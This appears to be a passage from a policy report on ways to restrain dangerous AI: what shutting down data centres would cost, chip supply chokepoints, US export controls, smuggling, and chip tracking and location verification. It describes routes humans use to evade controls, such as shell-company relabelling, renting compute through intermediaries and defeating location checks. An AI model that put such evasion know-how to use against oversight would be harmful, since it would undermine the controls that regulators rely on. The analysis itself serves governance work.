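The smallest of these figures is nearly five times the estimate for Microsoft's outage and more than the estimate for all government shutdowns in 2025. The terms from the NetLoss example would give a worldwide loss of only about $98 million a day. That is less than a fiftieth of what Parametrix estimates the CrowdStrike failure cost large American companies alone, which is another reason to distrust the example at this scale.

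Losing 30 per cent of world output for five days would cost about 0.4 per cent of a year's output. In financial terms alone, a shutdown would be worth that if it lowered the chance of losing a whole year's output by more than 0.4 percentage points. A government that believed a rogue AI threatened catastrophe might easily accept the cost, but it would have more trouble showing that a shutdown with many gaps would lower the risk by even that much. If the alarm were false, the lost output would bring no benefit.

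### Closing only the AI data centres

A government that closed only AI data centres would leave payments, email and telephones working, unless these services depended on the same buildings. Cloud companies do not generally publish what each building contains, so outsiders have to judge the overlap largely from what fails when a site goes offline.

In March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles forced three Amazon data centres offline, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, according to Kahn (2026) in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. After a fire at one site, the authorities cut the power to two clusters of Amazon data centres (The Express Tribune, 2026). An order to close AI sites by cutting their electricity would have much the same immediate effect.

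*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* lists banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software among the services that failed. Amazon said government bodies had lost services too, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). Amazon expected repairs to take at least a day. An orderly shutdown would not physically damage a data centre, so it could presumably reopen sooner.

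The London power failure affected only one of Google's three London zones, yet it disrupted 38 Google services, several banks, parcel deliveries and the video system for remote court hearings in England and Wales. Most services were working again after six hours, according to Khaleej Times' *UK power outage hits Google Cloud services, disrupts Revolut banking* (2026), and ITPro puts the whole outage at about eight hours.

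These were ordinary cloud sites, and closing a building full of AI chips would probably disrupt fewer everyday services. Lee Sustar, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told TechTarget that the big cloud companies are moving investment from older general-purpose servers to data centres designed around AI chips. That should make AI easier to separate physically from other services. But Sustar also expects the neglected older equipment to cause more long outages, which would leave less spare capacity if a government closed a mixed site.

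The cost would also depend on what exactly the government switched off:

- **The power to a mixed site.** Any banking or government services in the building would stop along with the AI.
- **Only the AI chips.** Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents running there would stop. So would the parts of ordinary services that rely on an AI model, such as automated replies to customers.
- **Only clusters used for training.** Developers would lose time, but no customer would lose a service that day.

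AI and ordinary services can also depend on each other when they are in different buildings. When Microsoft's email failed, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported errors in the tools that connect their AI systems to customers' Microsoft accounts. Companies can in turn depend on AI models that they build into their work. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that such work "could be disrupted overnight" if a model suddenly became unavailable.

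Investment in AI adds little to the cost of a brief closure. If AI equipment lasts five years, a day's closure would waste about $55 million of working life for every $100 billion of equipment. For a trillion dollars' worth, the loss would be about $550 million a day, a small fraction of the $33 billion in the illustration. But a permanent closure would destroy most of the value of the investment, and lenders as well as shareholders would bear the loss.

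The larger cost of a temporary closure would be the work that businesses could no longer do. That cost depends on how well businesses can manage without AI, not only on how many use it. During Microsoft's outage the Indian airline IndiGo had trouble answering customers' emails, but its flight operations continued. A company that uses AI to draft letters can write them by hand for a week only if it has kept the staff who used to write them. If closing AI data centres stopped 1 per cent of world economic activity, the loss would be about $3.3 billion a day on the assumptions used above. That percentage should rise as more companies lose the ability to do the work without AI.

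### Whether waiting makes a shutdown harder

Some people conclude that governments should act early, because more voters and companies have a reason to oppose a shutdown as dependence grows. The response to recent outages supports part of this argument. After the London failure, two British financial regulators asked Google for information under rules that treat it as critical to the financial sector. Microsoft now aims to fix future incidents worldwide in under an hour, according to *Microsoft-Aktie versucht sich an leichter Erholung* (2026). Customers and regulators want these services to be harder to interrupt, so a government that wanted the ability to interrupt them would have to argue against both.

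However, dependence does not always prevent a shutdown. Iran's government kept its shutdown going for months, although its leaders face less pressure from voters than those of a democracy. In the Emirates, the authorities cut power to the Amazon sites because of a fire, even though banks relied on those sites. A rogue AI might give no such obvious sign of danger, and the expected losses would then matter more in the decision. No democracy has yet closed its AI data centres, so the political claim remains plausible but untested.

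The main reply is that governments can reduce the harm from a shutdown in advance by keeping essential services separate from AI and rehearsing what to do without it. Microsoft's outage offers some support for this. Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* reports that Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint could move to another gateway and recovered before the email system, which could not. In Amazon's outage, customers who kept copies of their database in other regions could still use them.

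Fallbacks can also fail, or make matters worse. Amazon's customer support system switched to another region as planned, but a faulty component then locked out legitimate users. Microsoft moved Teams to another gateway as a routine protective measure, and the extra traffic helped to cause the outage. Similarly, if a government closed one AI company's data centres, that company's customers would rush to competitors, who might not have enough chips to serve them.

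Few companies seem ready for even a small shutdown. ITPro cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79 per cent had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks had predicted 60 per cent. Kiteworks is a software company with an interest in the problem, as are the employers of most of the people ITPro interviewed, but the interviewees' basic advice is sensible. Companies should list the important processes that use AI, find out which providers they rely on, and plan how to continue without those providers.

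Barlet also advises companies to have alternative AI models available. This would help if one developer had to suspend its model, but not if a government closed every large AI data centre. Companies would then have to fall back on ordinary software or people who still knew how to do the work. Keeping those people would use up much of the money companies hoped to save with AI, so many companies will not do it unless regulators require it.

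Better preparation might not reduce the total cost either. Barlet expects clear safety rules to make businesses more willing to invest in AI. If he is right, each company would lose less in a shutdown, but more companies would be using AI when it happened. Regulators could limit this effect by focusing on essential services. The European Union already has rules on how well financial firms' technology must withstand failures, and it could add a test in which a bank must keep taking payments with every outside AI model switched off.

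## Where the supply of AI chips can be controlled

Limiting the supply of chips would not switch off anything people use today, so it would avoid most of the harm of an internet shutdown. It also looks practical, because very few companies can make the chips. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, and the results are the best available evidence of what such limits can do.

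### From lithography machine to rented computing

Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto silicon discs, a process called lithography. Finer circuits make chips faster and more efficient, and the finest require extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that use it. The German company Zeiss makes the optics for these machines.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all AI processors in a couple of plants, according to the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips but are perhaps a few years behind TSMC. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is further behind.

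A processor can work only as fast as data reach it, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked on top of one another. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate this market. In the next step, packaging, a manufacturer mounts the processor and the memory close together on a shared base. TSMC does much of this work, and specialist packaging firms do some of the rest.

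Nvidia designs most AI chips but has no factory to make them. Its customers install the finished chips in data centres, and many of these customers rent out the computing power. Lennart Heim, a researcher on the compute governance studies described earlier, said in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* that this makes the cloud "another choke point".

| Stage | Leading firms | Their share | Governments with direct authority | Possible substitutes |
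|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finest lithography | ASML | All | Netherlands | None at present |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Almost all AI processors | Taiwan | Samsung and Intel |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Most of the market between them | South Korea, United States | Each of the three for the others |
| Packaging | TSMC and specialist firms | Less concentrated | Taiwan and several others | Other packaging firms |
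| Chip design | Nvidia | Most AI chips | United States | AMD, Google, Huawei |
| Cloud rental | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Over 62% of all cloud services | United States and the host country | Any company that can buy enough chips |

How long a newcomer would need is much less certain than these shares. ASML's history gives some idea for lithography. It delivered its first pre-production extreme ultraviolet machine in 2010, and chipmakers began using the technology for volume production only around 2019. A newcomer would know that the method works, which ASML did not, but would have to find or build its own suppliers for thousands of parts. The MIRI team says China is trying to replicate every stage but is making slow progress.

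### When concentration gives control

A stage of supply is a chokepoint only if customers who lose access cannot find a substitute soon enough to matter, and if its suppliers are subject to a government that is able and willing to cut those customers off. A large market share does not always give a supplier the power to exclude customers.

South Korea and the United States would have to act together to cut off a country's supply of memory chips. If South Korea alone stopped exports, Micron could still supply the country, and if the United States alone did so, the two Korean companies could. In chip design, the US government can exclude a customer by itself, because Nvidia, AMD and Google are all American. Nvidia alone could not, since the customer could use chips from AMD or Google.

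China controls much of the supply of some critical minerals. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US Geological Survey estimates that China mined 36 per cent of the world's antimony in 2025 and produced 99 per cent of its primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors. Buyers cut off from China could bid for the other 64 per cent of antimony, but at first they would find almost no gallium elsewhere. However, many countries refine aluminium ore and could probably start recovering gallium as a by-product much sooner than anyone could copy ASML's machines.

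Cloud rental is the weakest chokepoint in the table because it is the easiest stage to enter. Anyone with money, electricity and a supply of chips can open a data centre. But Heim points out in the same interview that cloud rental has one great advantage over the earlier stages, which is that a provider can end a customer's access at any moment, while a government finds it much harder to control a chip that has already left the country.

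### How states exploit central positions

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave the general theory in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They started from the finding that many networks grow around a few heavily connected hubs, and asked what a state gains from having authority over such hubs. They then traced the history of the internet and of the network banks use to send one another messages about payments.

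They describe two advantages. A state can collect information that passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, and deny others the use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages for banks around the world, illustrates both. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained its records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

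In their account, a state needs both authority over a hub and laws and agencies suited to using it. The United States gathered a great deal of information through its internet companies, but it had no comparable institutions for cutting other countries off from the internet. That fits the legal doubts about an American internet shutdown. For chips, however, it has an established export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the Commerce Department.

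The study examines networks in which the United States was already central, so it cannot show how often such pressure fails. Farrell and Newman also recognise that using a hub as a weapon gives its victims a reason to build another. The theory is harder to apply to hardware, because a company that loses access to Nvidia can't buy new chips but keeps those it already has, whereas a bank that loses access to SWIFT loses the service that day.

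### Which countries host AI compute

A few countries control chip manufacturing, but any country with AI data centres on its territory can regulate what happens in them. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) tried to find out which countries have such data centres. They listed every cloud region (a cluster of linked data centres near a named city) that six large American and Chinese providers offered in October 2023, and recorded which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each. They also interviewed ten experts.

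The six providers had 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of the regions, in 30 countries, offered AI chips. China had 27 of these and the United States had 22, together almost as many as the rest of the world. The quality of the chips differed more between countries than the number of regions did. The H100, then Nvidia's newest, was available only in eight American regions and one Dutch region.

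Lehdonvirta and colleagues divide the world into three groups. Seventeen countries and territories, the "Compute North", offered chips suitable for training large models. Another 13, the "Compute South", offered only the older V100, which is adequate for running models. All other countries form the "Compute Desert". A government in the North could require an audit before a model is trained on its territory. A government in the South could at most decide which finished models run there, and a government in the Desert has no such chips to regulate.

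Export controls can explain why China had no H100s, but not why most other countries had none. The experts suggested that new chips reach the American market first, and that providers prefer a few very large sites for training because customers can send the work there from anywhere. Providers spread the older chips more widely for running models, because a voice assistant, for example, responds too slowly if its server is on another continent.

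The census counts regions rather than chips, so a region with a few dozen H100s counts the same as one with tens of thousands. It also leaves out Google's own AI chips and all private clusters, which can be large. Meta's chief executive said at about that time that his company was investing in 340,000 H100s and A100s. The researchers acknowledge these gaps, and their interviewees thought counting chips would make the American lead look larger.

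Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil were all in the Compute South in 2023. By November 2026, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). That month the United States began to require licences for advanced AI chips going to those four countries and Brazil, because it considered them likely places for chips to be diverted.

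A more basic objection is that location may matter less than Lehdonvirta and colleagues assume. They themselves suggest that future work should consider the nationality of cloud companies, since an American company must obey American law wherever its servers are. Under the new rules, the US government also claims authority over foreign companies' data centres because the chips inside contain American technology. A host country can regulate its data centres, but it depends on the US government for access to more chips.

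### Four years of American export controls

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the technology for making them. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which it designed to fall just below the limits. A year later the government tightened the limits to include these chips and extended the restrictions to the Middle East and to the overseas operations of companies headquartered in China (Head Topics, *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*).

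In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licence requirement, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. In May, days before the rule was to take effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. For the next year and a half, Chinese companies had three main ways to get American computing power outside the official licences: smuggling, renting, and, for some, buying through companies in third countries.

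**Smuggling.** Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). After questioning Nvidia's general counsel, Representative Brian Mast compared the company's controls to those of a maker of video game chips (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). Huang had good reason to play smuggling down, so his admission is good evidence that it happens, though it doesn't show how many chips are involved.

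The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. US authorities have spent more than two years examining whether it diverted chips to China, and in November 2026 they put it and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Until November 2026, sellers could ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore without a government licence.

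The census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues could not have detected smuggled chips. One of their interviewees expected such chips to go into private clusters, because a public cloud provider that advertised them would risk its lawful business with Nvidia. The absence of H100s from Chinese cloud catalogues therefore shows little more than that the controls kept them off the open market. Tracking chips after sale could help detect smuggled ones.

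A 2023 US rule prohibited exporting AI chips to other countries "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters. It did not explicitly mention renting, where a data centre in Malaysia, for example, keeps the chips and sells their computing power to China. Many companies concluded that renting was legal, and some built data centres for it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now takes the position that it was never legal.

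Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence if they know that their AI chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company from China or another arms-embargoed country more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and so scores about 15,840, which puts the limit at roughly 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports the same figure.

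On the assumptions used earlier for Amazon's cluster, 750 H100s would take nearly three years to complete a training run the size of GPT-4's. But they could finish a run of 10²³ FLOP in about five days, or run perhaps 20 copies of a large model. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share work, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers. Those chips would be of little use for one large training run but would work well for running many copies of a finished model.

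The same rule makes it harder to order an AI chip by passing it off as another kind of chip. Chip factories and packaging firms must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise. Fabrication is the right place for this check because there are far fewer advanced chip factories than data centres.

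### The H200, and who is now refusing it

The Trump administration also opened a legal route in December 2025, when the president agreed to sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States, checks on buyers and a 25 per cent tariff on chips that pass through the country.

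Another condition is that the seller may ship to China at most half as many chips as it ships to American customers for use in the United States. If American purchases doubled, the limit for China would double too, so the condition might preserve an American lead but would not by itself slow the growth of AI in either country.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, but far fewer arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

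By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, and that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter.

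American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so those 600,000 chips have already cleared American export controls. If they were all linked and used as efficiently as in the earlier example, they would complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in about 31 hours. Nobody is likely to build a single cluster from them, but the comparison shows roughly how much computing power now depends on a Chinese import decision.

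Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that shipments had ended, without explaining why (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). The US government has never approved sales of Blackwell, the next and more powerful generation, to China.

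As of early December 2026, US law allows H200 sales to China under licence, but Nvidia is not selling the chips there, and China restricts their import. Any of these could change quickly. Nvidia reinstated Huang, the best-known advocate of selling to China, on 23 November, and the company could resume shipments without a change in the law.

### Chinese chips and Chinese counter-controls

James describes Chinese-made chips as having cornered the Chinese market. This is weak evidence of how many chips China can make, because American chips were mostly absent and any domestic supplier could win a large share. Chinese companies rent computing power in Malaysia and seek hundreds of thousands of H200s, which suggests that they can't buy enough equally good chips at home.

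Supporters of the controls can point to the shortage as a sign that the controls work. Critics, including Huang, argue that keeping American companies out of China gives the market to their Chinese competitors, who can use the revenue to improve. Both may be right, because the controls could hold China back for several years and still leave it with a complete supply chain of its own. American permission to sell would no longer be enough to prevent this, though, because Beijing is reluctant to admit the H200.

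China has also retaliated by restricting exports of materials whose supply it controls. It banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States in December 2024, after the Biden administration widened the chip controls. It restricted seven rare earth elements in April 2025 and more in October, as reported in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). According to The Straits Times, these measures helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

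The two presidents agreed a truce in South Korea in late October 2025. China suspended the mineral ban the next month and has now extended the suspension until 27 January 2027. Exporters still need licences, and a separate ban on exports for American military use remains in force. China's Commerce Ministry said the November chip rule broke the presidents' understandings, and threatened countermeasures.

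A government that controls chips has to consider retaliation against its other industries. This threat limits how long and how strictly the United States can apply its controls, since China may respond to restrictions on its chip buyers by cutting off materials that American factories need.

### What happens to chips already installed

Even a perfect export ban would leave installed chips running. The November rule is meant to cover some of them. A foreign data centre needs a new authorisation if it starts selling a restricted customer computing power from chips it already has. Providers that already exceed the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

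But BIS cannot switch off a machine in another country. Its main threat is to refuse a company future chips or blacklist it. This should work well against a cloud provider that plans to expand, but not against one that already has all the chips it needs, or against a rogue AI that doesn't care whether the provider can buy more.

The MIRI team expects the stock of installed chips outside a future agreement to shrink as chips fail with use and become obsolete. How soon this happens depends on how old the chips are. The figures below assume that every chip lasts exactly five years. They cover two cases, one in which the computing capacity delivered each year stays constant and one in which it doubles each year.

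| Years after all deliveries stop | Capacity left, steady deliveries | Capacity left, deliveries doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 97% |
| 2 | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | 40% | 77% |
| 4 | 20% | 52% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

When an industry has been growing fast, most of its chips are fairly new, so more than three quarters of its capacity would remain three years after a complete halt in supply. The real decline would probably be even slower, because companies retire old chips mainly to replace them with better ones. Without replacements, they would repair the old chips and run them for longer.

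Supply controls can slow growth and help prevent a training run that needs more chips than anyone yet has. They cannot prevent a run that existing clusters can complete, and developers in the United States already have very large clusters.

### Could a coalition restrain everyone else?

The MIRI team proposes to use the supply chain much more ambitiously, to back an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The usual objection is that countries outside the agreement would carry on and overtake those inside. The team accepts that a halt by the leading country alone would probably fail for this reason.

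It argues that the agreement does not need every country. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, along with Taiwan and the Netherlands, no outsider could make competitive chips. Members would refuse to export chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, and would supervise their own large clusters so that outsiders could not rent access to the chips instead. In his interview, Heim similarly suggests that chips should go only to countries that enforce the rules on their use.

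Members would offer outsiders access to supervised computing for harmless uses, and would threaten trade restrictions against those that refused. If an outsider still pursued superintelligence, members would impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable its hardware. The team acknowledges that outsiders could weaken the scheme by attracting researchers from member countries or finding algorithms that need fewer chips. A country that thought it could win might also rush to build superintelligence before anyone stopped it.

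The argument is convincing for chip manufacturing as long as China is a member. Members would then have authority over every company in the table above, as well as SMIC and Huawei. A country starting from nothing would need its own equivalents of ASML, TSMC and the memory makers, and could hardly build them in secret.

If China stays outside the coalition, the mixed record of American export controls since 2022 is a fair guide to what to expect. The controls seem to have left Chinese companies short of the best chips. But they did not prevent smuggling, they let Chinese companies rent chips on a large scale for years, and they gave China a reason to build a supply chain outside the coalition's reach. Some of these failures were policy choices, since the United States could have closed the renting route in 2023 and refused to allow sales of the H200 to China. A coalition that believed human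 survival was at stake would presumably be stricter. However, American policy on these chips has reversed more than once in four years, and the coalition would need many governments to stay consistent for much longer.

The team compares the task with nuclear non-proliferation and gives North Korea as an example of how the world can treat a country that breaks the rules. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, which was a bad outcome but a survivable one. The team thinks one misaligned superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone. If so, a coalition that punished violators without stopping them would have failed. Success therefore depends largely on the ability to detect and disrupt a hidden project, and less on the chip supply chain than the argument first suggests.

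The coalition's control would also weaken over time, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Heim, worried that a home computer might be enough within a decade or two, and Heim claimed only that limits on compute would give people more time. The MIRI team warns that its agreement becomes harder to enforce with every year of delay.

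### Dismantling the supply chain

Some campaigners want governments to close the factories that make the most advanced AI chips, along with much of the industry that supplies those factories, and to get rid of the chips already in data centres. Governments would buy out the companies and pay a premium to anyone who handed in an unregistered chip. A treaty, perhaps starting with the United States and China, would let countries check one another's compliance.

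This goes much further than a moratorium on data centres, and unlike an export ban, it covers chips that are already installed. Its supporters also argue that it is less intrusive. If powerful chips remain common and dangerous AI becomes cheap to build, governments may feel they have to monitor what everyone does with a computer. Without the chips, they would need to monitor only the few people who know how to make them.

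Closing the advanced chip factories would also stop production of processors for phones, laptops and ordinary servers, which are made on the same lines as AI chips. AI chips were only a tiny part of high-end output in 2022, though their share has surely risen since. Supporters of closing the factories say people would lose little except AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much in recent years, but this underestimates the harm. Governments could avoid most of it by banning only the fabrication of AI chips and leaving the lines open for other products, with inspectors to check the designs.

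A ban of that kind would be easier to evade and to reverse than closing the factories. Closures would last longer because no single employee knows how to make an advanced chip, and the large teams that do would disperse. Governments might therefore need many years to restore chip production if they later decided AI was safe enough to resume, or found that a country outside the treaty had kept its own factories.

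## Finding and monitoring AI chips and data centres

Supply controls determine who gets new chips. To limit what people do with chips, an authority also has to know where the chips are, who is using them and what they are computing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gave an early design for a system that would let governments check that nobody, including another government, had used large numbers of AI chips for a forbidden training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of methods for overseeing anyone who uses thousands of AI chips for several months.

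The table lists the steps in the order in which an authority would take them.

| Step | What it reveals | Who holds the information | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record chips at sale | First buyer and serial number | Chipmakers and dealers | Sellers keep their own records; a shared international register is a proposal |
| Track transfers | Later owners and locations | Owners, dealers, customs | Partly in use under export law |
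| Identify cloud customers | Who rents the chips, and who owns that company | Cloud providers and exporters | In use for American chips abroad |
| Look for large sites | Buildings with heavy power use | Electricity companies, satellite operators, intelligence agencies | Available now as supporting evidence |
| Verify chip location | How far a chip can be from a known point | Chip owners, and Nvidia if they share it | In use on some Nvidia chips |
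| Inspect sites | Whether chips are present and intact | Whoever inspects | Nvidia checks some customers; international inspections are a proposal |
| Check the computing | Whether a job matches its description | Operators and inspectors | Researchers have built some parts |

### Recording chips and following them

A register of AI chips would start at the factory. Few companies make the chips, and the chips have serial numbers, often burned into the hardware, so the register could be nearly complete at first. Tracking every chip after that would be laborious. Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples from manufacture to destruction, and perhaps exempting people who own only a few chips.

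Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose a company has a million registered chips and has secretly sold 10,000 of them. If an inspector asks to see 230 chips chosen at random from the register, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one will be missing. With 460 chips, the chance is 99 per cent. But this method can't detect chips that were never registered. Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that governments might be unable to find many of them.

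Current methods of tracking chip transfers are much weaker. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, describes the usual smuggling route. A shell company legally imports the chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. The chipmaker's records would still show a lawful sale. Smuggled shipments range from a handful of chips to about 10,000.

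Investigators can find some of this in trade records. C4ADS, a non-profit organisation, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of certain Nvidia chips on Southeast Asian routes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. It also linked $4.6 billion of purchases to Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, though purchases don't prove smuggling. But the Financial Times found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. The two investigations used different methods, so the gap between their figures doesn't measure how much trade records miss, but it suggests that trade records alone miss most of the traffic.

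Governments are adding new sources of information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA). In the five countries where shipments now need US export licences, shipments to American-owned companies can be exempt, but only with monthly reports, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Informants could also reveal transfers that don't appear in any document. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in May, would pay them between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines that result from their reports (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*).

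### Knowing who rents the chips

Under the American rule on remote access, an exporter is expected to keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including who ultimately owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the matter before shipping, according to National Law Review. The rule also covers computing power that a Chinese company rents through an intermediary, so suppliers may need to know about their customers' customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle suppliers to ask for this information.

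The rule took effect only on 19 November, so there is no record yet of whether it works. Its main limitation for controlling dangerous AI is that it screens for companies from particular countries, so an American developer could rent 50,000 chips without being flagged, whatever it planned to train.

A provider cannot apply the rule correctly just by knowing who its customer is, because the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. The provider also has to know what the customer is computing, and ownership records do not contain that information.

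These checks also take up honest companies' time. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server company with a base in Malaysia, says customers who had already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance, and he worries about "vilifying an entire region" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He still supports the checks if they get chips to the right people.

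### Finding large sites from outside

Electricity companies know how much power a data centre uses, satellites can photograph its buildings and cooling equipment, and infrared images can show the heat it gives off. Baker and colleagues treat this as supporting evidence, because a determined government could disguise or conceal a site. But this would add expense and involve more contractors and staff, any of whom might reveal it.

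It is easier to find large data centres from their power use than to tell which ones run AI. The roughly 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023 totalled at least 14,000 megawatts. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped half a million H100s that year. At 10.2 kilowatts per eight chips, the figure used earlier, all of those chips would have needed about 640 megawatts, less than 5 per cent of the total. Nobody could have worked out which sites held them from electricity figures alone. Identifying AI sites is easier now because companies build many of the largest data centres specifically for AI.

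Small clusters are much harder to find. A developer willing to wait a year could complete a training run the size of GPT-4's with about 2,100 H100s, which would draw less than 3 megawatts before cooling. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several smaller sites. It is hard to say how often such searches fail, because nobody has a list of the sites they missed.

### Measuring where a chip is

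Modern AI chips can prove their identity with a secret cryptographic key. An inspector can use this to test an owner's claim about where a chip is. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures how long the reply takes to arrive. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

Suppose an owner says that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a server in Singapore, and the chip's reply to a message from the server arrives 8 milliseconds after the message was sent. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so the round trip can be at most 1,600 kilometres, and the chip must be within 800 kilometres of Singapore. Radio signals travel about 50% faster, but even if the route included a radio link, the chip would have to be within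 1,200 kilometres. It therefore cannot be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away.

The test cannot prove that a chip is in China. A slow network might delay the reply from Kuala Lumpur to 30 milliseconds, which would only show that the chip is within 3,000 kilometres of the server, a range that includes Hong Kong. An inspector who treated every slow reply as a sign of smuggling would accuse many honest owners. Servers closer to the chip and measurements from several directions would help. The error rate depends on the local network and on how strict a time limit the inspector sets.

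An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer unless someone extracts the chip's key and uses it to reply from another machine. A chip that is switched off or disconnected from the internet can't reply, so someone has to go and look for it.

Transformer reports that researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software also estimates location from network delay and other data from the chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The US government could then use the results in audits. Martin reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

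Customers install Fleet Intelligence themselves, and Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from all of them, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia has also not said how it will enforce the requirement or punish those who ignore it (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). The software should be good at confirming that honest customers still have their chips, but a smuggler would not install it. Nvidia therefore has to compare the chips that report with the chips it has sold and track down the ones that don't report.

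### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to none in March 2026. That version did not require companies to build in location tracking or a way to disable chips remotely, and it let them comply through existing security practices (ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026)).

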